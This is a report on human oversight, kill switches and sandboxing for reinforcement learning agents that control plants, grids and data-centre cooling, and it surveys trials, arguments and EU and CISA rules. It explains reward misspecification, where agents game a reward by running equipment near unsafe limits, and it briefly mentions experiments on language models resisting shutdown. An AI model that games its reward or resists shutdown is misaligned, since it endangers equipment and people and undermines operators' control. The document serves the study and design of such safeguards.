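# Human oversight, kill switches and sandboxing for reinforcement learning agents in infrastructure

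## How reinforcement learning agents run infrastructure, and what the three safeguards are

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, receives a score after each decision, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total score over time. RL agents now move valves in a Japanese chemical plant and help run a Saudi gas plant, and researchers are developing others for power grids, railways and air traffic. All of these depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. A bad decision in these settings can injure people or cut off a supply that a whole region needs. Buyers, operators and regulators therefore tend to ask for three safeguards: people who can supervise and overrule the agent, a switch that takes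 control away from it, and a sandbox that limits the harm it can do during testing and in operation.

### How an agent learns to control something

A reinforcement learning agent might set the cooling in a data centre, a building full of computers that fail if the air gets too warm. Every five minutes, the agent receives an observation consisting of the room temperatures, the weather outside and the electricity the chillers are drawing. It responds with an action, such as raising the target for the cold air from 20 °C to 21 °C. Five minutes later it receives a reward, a number calculated with a formula that engineers wrote beforehand. The reward might be minus the kilowatt-hours used, with another 100 points off if any machine overheated. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. A policy can be partly random, so *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement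 Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) writes it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s.

Training aims for the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, rather than the largest next reward. Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that turning the chillers down earns 20 points now for saving electricity but overheats a machine three steps later, which carries a penalty of 100 points. With γ at 0.99, the penalty counts as 100 × 0.99³, or about 97 points, and training steers the policy away from the saving. With γ at 0.5, it counts as only 12.5 points, and an agent that has learned its task perfectly will let the machine overheat. Only these numbers represent safety in the program, so a hazard that the engineers left out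 of the reward has no influence on what the agent learns.

The agent learns through many small corrections. In one common method, it keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each state s. After every step, the training program changes that estimate by α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]. The bracket is the difference between the step's value (the reward r plus the estimated value of the new state s′, discounted by γ) and the earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. In the University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces*, the head of a group that trains agents for grid control says that learning a useful policy takes several million steps, all of them simulated. The cooling agent, at one decision every five minutes, would need nine and a half years for its first million and would overheat machines while it learned.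 Agents for infrastructure therefore usually start training in a simulator.

Once the agent performs well in the simulator, the engineers can either freeze its policy, so that it keeps observing and acting but stops learning, or let it keep learning from the live building. A frozen policy is the one the engineers tested, but conditions change as new servers are installed, a pump wears, or a summer turns out hotter than any in the simulator. Such a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. An agent that keeps learning can adapt to the worn pump, but earlier test results no longer describe its current policy, and its supervisors' interventions become part of what it learns from.

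### Where an agent sits in a plant or grid

Plants and grids arrange their controls in layers, which engineers commonly number from the equipment upwards using the Purdue model. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. The right-hand column applies the model to the data centre.

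| Layer | What it contains | In the cooling example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometers, valves, fans |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process automatically | The controller that opens a chilled-water valve until the air reaches its target |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | The screen on which an operator watches one hall and changes its target |
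| 3: site-wide supervision | Monitoring and operational support across the site | The store of past readings, maintenance planning |
| 4–5: business networks | Office and company systems | Energy purchasing, reporting |

Control-room operators work through the supervisory layers. Below those layers, PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loops do much of the moment-to-moment control. These simple controllers compare a measurement with a target, called the set-point, and correct for the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change.

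Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, describes the different levels at which an agent can work in this stack in its account of a first plant trial. As an adviser, the agent proposes a set-point and an operator decides whether to use it. In supervisory control, the agent enters the set-point itself, and the PID loop still moves the valve. In direct control, the agent sets the valve position. Bad advice does no harm until somebody acts on it. A supervisory agent can choose a bad set-point, but the PID loop keeps regulating. If a direct controller hangs, the valve may stay where it was while the process keeps changing, unless something else takes over.

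An agent has a human in the loop when a person must approve each action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop when the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Even an agent that computes valve positions can have a human in the loop, if operators copy its settings into the control system by hand.

### What is in use and what is still research

In the electricity sector, RL is mostly at the research stage. Operators of transmission grids have to keep lines within their thermal limits, hold the voltage in a safe range and balance generation with load. They can relieve an overloaded line by paying power stations to change their output or, at almost no cost, by switching lines and rearranging the connections inside substations. Conventional optimisation struggles with the number of possible arrangements, as van der Sar and colleagues explain. Since 2019, the French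 operator RTE has used public competitions on simulated grids to draw RL researchers to the problem. Eric Veith, who leads the Oldenburg group, considers it "hardly feasible to conduct field tests with a real power grid" at present. The grid operators' own plans are cautious too. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes a European project with RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT that is developing tools to work with human operators, and autonomous systems under human supervision. The US Department of Energy is funding AI to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), though such tools need not use RL. If an agent only advises grid operators, the person in the control room would approve each action. The Oldenburg agent can switch on power stations and disconnect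 consumers without approval, but only in simulation.

Industry has gone further, and the best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR during the first trial and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. PID loops and more elaborate model-based control had not managed the task, partly because rain and snow upset the column. Yokogawa trained an agent on a simulator of the plant with FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), an RL algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers checked the agent's choices against past operating data, including periods when something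 had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura recounts that operators then spent six months reviewing the agent's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the agent ran the column directly for 840 hours, without anyone approving its actions. Rule-based limits restricted what it could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an operation unless certain conditions hold) stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to ordinary control. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. The operators were not entirely at ease, however. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several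 times to ask whether it was all right to stop the agent, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

A revised model took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Over the following year it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used about 40% less steam than manual control had. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption, and Sakura reported in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Improvements come as new versions, and staff can return to the old version if a new one performs poorly. This suggests that the policy is frozen, though Yokogawa does not say so explicitly.

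All of this information comes from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Even if the reports are accurate, n hours without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n, assuming a constant rate. The 840 hours therefore rule out rates above one failure in 280 hours. Four full years, or about 35,000 hours, would rule out rates above roughly one in 12,000 hours, but the model controlling this column has changed at least once in that time.

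Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger process. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several coordinated FKDPP agents that directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These agents were also trained on a simulator and act without approval of each move. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its plant control system that supports such agents, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, the agent runs inside the field controller and operators follow it from their usual screens, as they would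 a PID loop. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* offers the same algorithm for a small machine controller. The first project took eighteen months of joint work. Customers who buy the function ready-made will have to decide whether to repeat the half-year in which people checked every setting.

Internet services use RL for decisions that are made too quickly for a person to approve each one. Google DeepMind reported in 2022 that MuZero, an RL program that first mastered board games, was choosing compression settings for part of YouTube's video traffic and cutting the data sent by about 4%. Researchers have also proposed using RL to assign jobs to servers and steer traffic around congested links, which a large network does many times a second. People can instead set limits in advance, monitor average results and switch back to the old rule. A poor compression choice blurs a viewer's picture,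 so a live trial is far easier to justify than on a chemical column. However, a routing error that spreads can take down a service. Running the data centres behind these services is closer to industrial control, and Google has automated the cooling of its own.

### RL controllers and language-model agents

Many of the AI agents in current news are instead built on large language models. Such a model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and its developers then often use RL to make it better at following instructions and completing tasks. It becomes a language-model agent when it has access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to CISA, language models are typically found in the business layers, 4 and 5, and predictive machine learning in layers 0 to 3. But CISA's definition of an AI agent covers both software built on language models and software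 that combines other learning methods, so a contract or safety case that says only "agent" doesn't make clear which kind the supplier means.

The Yokkaichi agent works only with the readings from one column and the positions of two valves. It cannot read an e-mail, find out that an operator plans to replace it, or write itself a new tool. A language-model agent may be able to do all of these things. It also takes in text that an attacker may have planted, and it can answer the same request differently each time because developers usually build randomness into its output. Experiments on whether language models resist shutdown are therefore weak evidence about how a valve controller will behave, and four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi are no reason to let a language model control the valves. Both kinds of system do share the problems that arise from reward itself, since either can learn to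 score well in a way that its designers did not intend.

### Oversight, kill switches and sandboxes

Human oversight means that people can see what an agent is doing, judge whether it is right, and have the authority and the means to change it. They may approve each action or watch and intervene. Oversight is meant to catch errors of judgement, where the policy rates an action highly but an experienced person would not. These errors arise when the reward omits something or the plant enters a condition that training did not cover. For example, a data centre technician may know that a contractor has left a wall panel open, which no sensor records.

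A kill switch quickly removes an agent's control. A person may press it, or a monitor may trip it when a reading crosses a limit. It is meant for an agent that is already doing damage, has crashed or has been taken over by an intruder, when there is no time to find out why. The computers still need cooling after the agent is removed, so the switch's effectiveness depends on the fallback controller, the simpler automation or manual procedure that takes over. Some plants can also enter a safe state, in which operators can leave the equipment without causing harm. At Yokkaichi the fallback is the ordinary control system, with people operating the two valves again.

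A sandbox is an environment that isolates an agent or restricts its effects on the real system. During testing it is usually a simulator, where a policy that overheats every machine in the hall does no damage and engineers can find the fault before it reaches equipment. In live use it consists of narrow permissions and hard limits. The cooling agent might be allowed to write one number, between 18 and 24 °C, to one controller, and have no connection to anything else. These limits guard against faults that testing missed, and they apply even when nobody is monitoring the system.

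## Why human oversight is argued to be necessary, and the case against relying on it

If hard limits on an agent apply even when nobody is monitoring it, a plant's owner might ask why anyone should monitor it. Advocates of human oversight usually cite gaps in the reward, rare events, failures that spread, policies that nobody can explain, attackers and responsibility. They often combine these arguments to support requiring a person to approve the agent's actions, but several of the arguments support only weaker oversight, such as having a person set the limits and review the results.

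### A reward that leaves something out

Engineers cannot express everything that matters in a plant as one number, so some harmful actions will score well. A person who knows what the engineers meant should be able to stop those actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem goal misspecification, meaning that the goal a developer gives a system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The report is about general-purpose AI, but RL controllers have the same problem.

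Suppose the machines in a data centre hall overheat above 27 °C. The chillers use 20 kWh every five minutes to hold the room at 20 °C, and half a kilowatt-hour less for each degree warmer. If the reward is minus the energy used, each extra degree adds half a point to the reward. The reward includes no penalty for heat, so the agent lets the room warm as far as the controls allow. If engineers cap the temperature at 27 °C, the agent runs at or near the cap, which does no harm until a chiller fails. If the room then warms by 1 °C a minute, staff have five minutes to act if it started at 22 °C, but only 30 seconds if it started at 26.5 °C.

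The obvious fix is to restore the 100-point penalty for overheating, which here applies above 27 °C. This discourages the agent from crossing the limit but not from running close to it. The reward in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) similarly has no temperature penalty between 20 and 26 °C. An agent that could predict the temperature perfectly would keep it right at the limit. If the temperature fluctuates, the agent learns to leave a margin, but only the margin that maximizes its expected points. Each extra degree earns 0.5 points, so the agent gains by allowing it whenever it raises the chance of losing 100 points by less than 0.5 percentage points. An added risk of 0.5 percentage points at each of the day's 288 decisions comes to about 1.4 more overheated intervals a day on average.

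A penalty that starts well below the limit works better. The engineers could take off 2 points for every degree above 24 °C and keep the large penalty at 27 °C. The agent then gains half a point and loses two for each degree above 24 °C, so it settles at 24 °C, three degrees below the limit. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for managing data centres in several locations, gives its cooling agent a similar reward, with a small penalty for set-points near the permitted limits and an optional larger one when the temperature inside exceeds a safe threshold.

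The new penalty still depends on the thermometers. If they drift until they read 2 °C low, the room can reach 26 °C without the agent losing points. The penalty also doesn't cover wear. An agent might save a little energy by switching a chiller on and off repeatedly, which damages the machine without warming the room. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) includes a separate term in the reward for a university's chillers to discourage frequent switching. Engineers can add such terms only for hazards they have already thought of.

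A live trial shows how hard it is to anticipate every constraint an agent needs. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane ran at a university and a mixed commercial building. Its reward was minus the energy used, and the team handled everything else as constraints. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but they found it very difficult to list the rules beforehand. The team ended up with 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on the sensor readings. Some combinations of constraints left the agent with no permitted action, and the buildings' existing rule-based controller also broke some of them.

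This trial supports the premise that a reward will leave things out, but it gives less support to having people approve each action. People were indispensable because they compared the agent's behaviour with the old controller's, noticed what was wrong and rewrote the constraints. Between those reviews, the program discarded actions that it predicted would break a constraint. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, also favours automatic correction. It describes a system that first imitated existing control and then had its actions corrected before use, which cut temperature violations far more than adjusting the reward did.

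### Rare events and unfamiliar conditions

Another argument for human oversight is based on distribution shift. Agents train mostly on ordinary conditions, and a learned policy is unreliable in conditions it has rarely or never encountered. Because emergencies are rare, the agent is least reliable when mistakes do the most harm, so a person should be ready to take over. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists "rare but critical contingencies" among the reasons RL remains hard to deploy on power grids.

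An agent may see few examples of rare events in training. An event that happens once a year falls in one of about 105,000 five-minute steps, so a million simulated steps would include it nine or ten times. Engineers can make the simulator produce it more often, but only if they know about it. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from ordinary conditions. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

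Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, measured how a sudden change affected a plain RL agent on a small simulated grid. In normal conditions, the agent kept the grid running for an average of 164 of 200 steps. After Malik forced a line out of service, it lasted about 50 steps, and the most heavily loaded line reached 121% of its thermal limit on average. This evidence is weak because the stress test had only 20 episodes and the paper still contains drafting instructions about replacing its charts. On a much larger grid, apparently without forced outages, a plain agent kept the grid running for all 200 steps.

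Even with better data, the conclusion holds only if people would handle the emergency better than machines. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, doubt that either is sufficient alone. In novel conditions an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People under stress attend to fewer things, tolerate less complexity and misjudge more often. But they can also reinterpret a situation and improvise, which is valuable in a crisis that lasts for hours but much less so in one that ends before they have read the alarm.

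### Failures that spread

When an overloaded power line disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that failures often spread through electricity and communications into other sectors, so a small error can do damage far from where it began. Some of that damage, such as a ruined transformer or a death in a hospital without power, is permanent. Supporters of human oversight argue that a person should check an action before it takes effect, because correcting it afterwards may be too late.

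In *Load-Bearing*, a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course as AI gradually displaces human labour. They write that a model that fails at a bank might trigger a needless fraud alert, while a control system that fails at a utility might cut off power or water. They want safeguards in place now, before changes become too expensive. The report covers AI of all kinds in American infrastructure, and its warning about lost opportunities to intervene is a forecast that they would need staffing and incident figures to support.

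Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about general-purpose AI agents, whose failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. They add that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time, though evidence of this from deployed systems is limited. For example, if a company installed one cooling policy in fifty halls, any flaw in the policy would affect all of them.

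The speed of a cascading failure is a reason both for and against requiring human approval. A person can usefully check a plan to reconnect a network after a blackout, since a few minutes' delay may be acceptable and an error could cause a second blackout. But once lines are tripping within seconds of each other, only automatic equipment can contain the failure. The argument therefore supports requiring prior approval for actions that are slow and hard to reverse, but gives little reason to require it before equipment isolates a fault.

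### Policies that nobody can explain, and inputs that attackers can change

A neural network policy is a large set of numbers. Engineers cannot tell from these numbers why the agent chose an action, or easily prove that it will never choose a dangerous one. Proponents of oversight argue that if the policy itself cannot be checked, a person should check each decision. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) likewise treats purely black-box controllers as difficult to deploy in critical infrastructure, and proposes small adjustments to the cooling plant that people can audit.

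An approver cannot see the agent's reasons. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, the agent sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than the existing controller did. The plant used less electricity overall because the colder water let the chillers run more efficiently, but an operator who relied on experience might well have rejected the action as a waste of power.

The same team learned more by examining the prediction model before the agent used it. They changed one input at a time, such as the number of chillers running, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what cooling experts expected. Early versions of the model ignored the agent's actions. The historical data came from a controller that usually did the same thing, so the model could predict energy use well without learning what any action did. An operator who looked only at individual settings could easily have missed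 this, so the model's opacity is at least as good a reason to test it as to have a person approve its output.

One argument for human oversight is that an agent acts on its readings, so anyone who can falsify them can steer it. In the cooling example, an intruder who makes the thermometers read 4 °C low will cause the agent to hold the room at 28 °C, above the limit, without losing any points. Someone outside the program should therefore be able to notice and step in. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) describes attackers using AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers. Both warnings are about industrial systems in general rather than RL. Lee also runs Dragos, which sells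 protection against such attacks. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

But an operator whose screen shows the falsified readings will see a comfortable 24 °C. Human oversight helps here only if the operator has another source of information, such as a wall thermometer that is not connected to the network. An independent automatic sensor could serve the same purpose, and it would also work at night.

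### Someone to answer for the outcome

After a harmful outage, someone has to explain what happened, compensate those affected and correct the cause. A program can do none of these things, so advocates of oversight conclude that a person must have authority over it. Sharma and Pursiainen worry that autonomous operation blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses this as the "many hands problem", in which so many organisations help build and deploy an agent that responsibility becomes fragmented. The paper examines AI agents under the European Union's AI Act and finds the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

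Someone must be answerable for the agent's actions, but this requirement leaves open when that person should act. The manager who authorised the agent and the engineer who set its limits both made decisions that they can explain and answer for. Requiring an operator to approve each action adds accountability only if the operator has enough time and information to judge the action, and the authority to refuse it.

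### The case against relying on people

Critics of required oversight first argue that people can be too slow. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, explain a measure from grid operation called the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect automatically in 15 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator has three minutes to notice the problem, understand the proposal and approve it. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds because people are physically too slow, provided that the automation is designed to assure safety.

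Bengio and colleagues describe human oversight as essential in some safety-critical applications, but limited by the speed of human decisions and by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People make mistakes even when they have time, and an operator who approves nearly everything adds delay and catches very few errors. How often operators do this depends on the task and the design of the control room.

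Requiring human approval can also offset much of an agent's benefit. The agent that Luo and colleagues tested chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, within a minute of receiving its readings. At two minutes per approval, one day's decisions would take nearly ten hours of staff time. The agent saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from another RL agent in a working data centre. Some savings would remain even with approval, however. In 2016, Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a system that made recommendations. Critics objected that the claim had not been peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it, so the figure is doubtful. Google later moved to direct control, partly because its operators wanted less manual work.

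Opponents of human approval can also point out that the grid already depends on automatic protection. Equipment disconnects overloaded lines automatically, and requiring human consent first would make the grid more dangerous. But a protection device usually follows a short, fixed rule that engineers can test thoroughly, whereas a learned policy may respond to thousands of combinations of readings in ways that nobody has examined. The precedent therefore supports putting automatic checks around an RL agent but gives little reason to trust the agent itself.

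Relying on human oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. A technician who had to approve proposals for twenty halls, each producing one every five minutes, would have 15 seconds per proposal. If a bad one got through, the technician's approval would be in the log, and the company that set the workload could blame human error. When responsibility is spread over many organisations, the person named in the log is also the easiest to find. This is an argument about incentives, not a documented case from an RL-controlled plant.

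Finally, skilled people may not be available to intervene. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, warns that if employers assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career routes could collapse, leaving too few people able to do essential work. A plant that relies on its staff to take over in an emergency could not then count on that safeguard. Supporters of oversight can argue that this risk is a reason to keep people involved, so that they stay in practice.

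### Three positions

The most cautious position is that a person should approve every consequential action. Mussi and colleagues apply this to power grid congestion in a use case developed with RTE and TenneT. An AI assistant recommends actions, the operators choose what to do, and the assistant learns from their feedback. Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, where an error could cause major physical, social or environmental harm.

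A second view is that the agent can act by itself within fixed limits while people supervise. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this for steady operation, as long as a person can override the system when it misinterprets the situation. Yokogawa and ENEOS run the Yokkaichi column this way.

Other researchers, most directly Malik, put automatic safeguards first and have people set the limits in advance. A penalty in the reward gives only a soft guarantee, because the agent may still choose a heavily penalised action in unfamiliar conditions. Malik therefore adds a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if a line would overload. In the test with forced outages, this raised average survival from 50 steps to 158, and a redesigned agent with the shield lasted all 200. But the shield depends on an accurate model of the grid, and a one-step simulation can miss an overload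 that develops later. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as one option for railways, in which the system would reschedule trains by itself and supervisors would review its performance and adjust settings such as priorities and delay thresholds.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators in a single control room to switch between these positions or use several at once, depending on how severe an error would be and how quickly someone must respond. In an unexpected crisis, they want people to set the goals, safety limits and rules under which any automation continues.

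### What evidence would decide between them

The choice can be written as a comparison of costs. Having a person approve an action is worthwhile if

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × b

Here p is the probability that a proposed action is harmful, h is the share of harmful proposals the approver stops in time, and L is the loss from a harmful action. On the other side, c is the loss from review and delay, f is the share of good proposals the approver wrongly refuses, and b is the benefit of a good action.

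Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, that each harmful proposal would cause €100,000 of damage, and that the approver stops half of them. Each review then prevents an average of €5 of damage, so approval is worthwhile if a review costs €2 and wrongful refusals cost almost nothing. If a shield already stops 99 in every 100 harmful proposals, the average falls to five cents, and a review costs more than it saves. But if the action could cause €10 million of damage, the average is €5 again, even with the shield. This is a good reason to reserve approval for consequential actions, and to keep it for them even where automatic safeguards are in place.

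The result depends heavily on whether people catch what the shield misses. Both could miss a danger hidden by a falsified thermometer, which would bring h close to zero. Only the shield would miss an open wall panel that no sensor records. Plants could measure how often people catch the shield's misses during an advisory period like the six months at Yokkaichi, by recording every refusal and checking afterwards whether the rejected action would have done harm.

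A field trial could measure how much performance is lost by requiring human approval. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their agent and the existing controller for three months, excluded the first two hours after each handover, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The same design could alternate days with and without human approval. It would be a poor test of approval in emergencies, because three months may not include any.

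For emergencies, researchers would need to put trained operators in a realistic simulator and introduce outages, failed pumps and false readings. They could then assign the three arrangements at random and record how many harmful actions took effect. Malik's experiments had no human operators, and Malik calls studies with operators a critical step towards deployment. If operators stopped many of the failures that passed the shield, and did so before the deadline for a decision, approval would be worth its cost. If they approved most of those failures, the money would be better spent on independent sensors and better shields. If the shield failed in the same conditions as the agent, a plant could not rely on limits set in advance, however carefully people had chosen them.

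## What laws and official guidance require

Companies that put RL agents in charge of plants have plenty of official guidance on oversight and kill switches, but there is little binding law written for AI. The European Union has the most detailed rules, though their duties for infrastructure begin only in December 2027 and many controllers may fall outside them. Montana's legislature removed a shutdown requirement for AI in critical infrastructure from a bill before passing it. The kill-switch proposals of 2026 mostly concern large general-purpose models, which are very different from RL agents that control plant equipment.

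### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves most of its duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that qualify. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller used in one of these sectors is therefore high-risk under this entry only if it is intended as a safety component.

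The first condition is usually easy to check. The list includes power grids and waterworks, and it can include a commercial data centre because critical digital infrastructure covers cloud and data-centre services. The Yokkaichi column makes a raw material for rubber, so an identical column in Europe would fall outside this entry. It might still come under the Act through a separate rule on safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, which applies if an outside body has to assess the product.

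The second condition, that the system is a safety component, is harder to apply. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, describes safety components in infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the installation or people but that the installation does not need to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

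The data centre's cooling agent doesn't match the recital's description, because its purpose is to save electricity and the hall cannot run unless something controls the chillers. It fits the article's definition better, because machines overheat if the agent fails, which endangers property. Recitals guide the reading of a law but cannot override its articles, so a cautious supplier would treat the agent as high-risk.

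Under the narrower reading, a hall could, oddly, contain no high-risk AI even though a learned agent sets every chiller. If the engineers add a shield that forces the chillers on at 26 °C, the shield clearly has a safety function, so it is high-risk if it uses machine learning. But if the shield is a fixed rule that the engineers wrote, it is probably not an AI system, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Neither the agent nor the shield would then count as high-risk AI.

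Another exemption may apply to advisory agents. An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. The supplier must document this judgement. The exemption depends on the system not materially influencing the decision, so the judgement would be hard to defend for an agent whose set-points operators accept nearly every time.

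### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output in any situation, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

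Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. It does not require a person to approve each action of an infrastructure controller, so human-on-the-loop oversight could comply. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd.

The stop provision requires only that the AI system halt safely, but the chillers still need a controller afterwards. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require a fallback controller. The provider's general duty to manage foreseeable risks would probably rule out a stop button without one. A buyer would still do better to require the fallback in the contract than to rely on that reading.

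The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must monitor it, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the authorities must receive a report within two days. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

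If a provider describes in advance how a system will change as it keeps learning after installation, those changes do not trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. This rule suits a supplier who retrains a policy every year within stated limits. It is much harder to use for an agent that learns continuously from a live building, because the engineers would have to predict what it will learn.

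These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. They also changed other provisions, so anyone classifying a real controller will need the consolidated text.

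The duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier could therefore sell a cooling agent in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to meet Article 14. The Act does not directly specify whether retraining a policy counts as a significant design change, and the answer could be expensive for RL suppliers. Systems used by public authorities, which run many waterworks, must comply by a later deadline even if their design is unchanged.

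### Guidance from nine security agencies

The most specific official advice on AI in plants and grids is the guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. Nine agencies wrote it, three from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and all actions taken under it are voluntary.

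Its main recommendation on control is to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop. The agencies warn that problems with such a system can escalate before operators notice. The recommendation stops short of a ban, and the document does not state how much unsupervised control is too much. Yokogawa's agents in Japan and Saudi Arabia act without approval of each move. This goes against the general direction of the advice but would not clearly breach it even if it were binding.

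The agencies base the recommendation on safety and latency (the delay before a system responds). The safety reason is straightforward. Latency is a less convincing reason for human approval, because approval adds its own delay. If an AI system cannot meet a control loop's timing requirements, it is better to keep the system out of that loop.

Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the system's output falls below a standard for performance or safety. The document gives no figures, which is reasonable because it covers dams, factories and power stations. In the data centre, the owner might decide that the old controller takes over whenever two thermometers read above 25 °C or the agent misses one of its five-minute decisions. Writing these thresholds down before installation avoids arguments about them while the room is warming up.

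Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies want plants to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways of failing and the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also advise buyers to negotiate contracts that specify when an AI feature can be switched off and leave that control with the operator. This advice is useful because some vendors now build AI into equipment that plants buy for other reasons. The agencies also say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

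The nine agencies that published the guidance also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that an AI system may not meet the safety standards industrial equipment has to satisfy. A plant that follows every recommendation will therefore have a sensible arrangement but no certificate to prove it. The plant may still have reason to comply, because an insurer or a court could use the agencies' advice to judge whether it took reasonable care.

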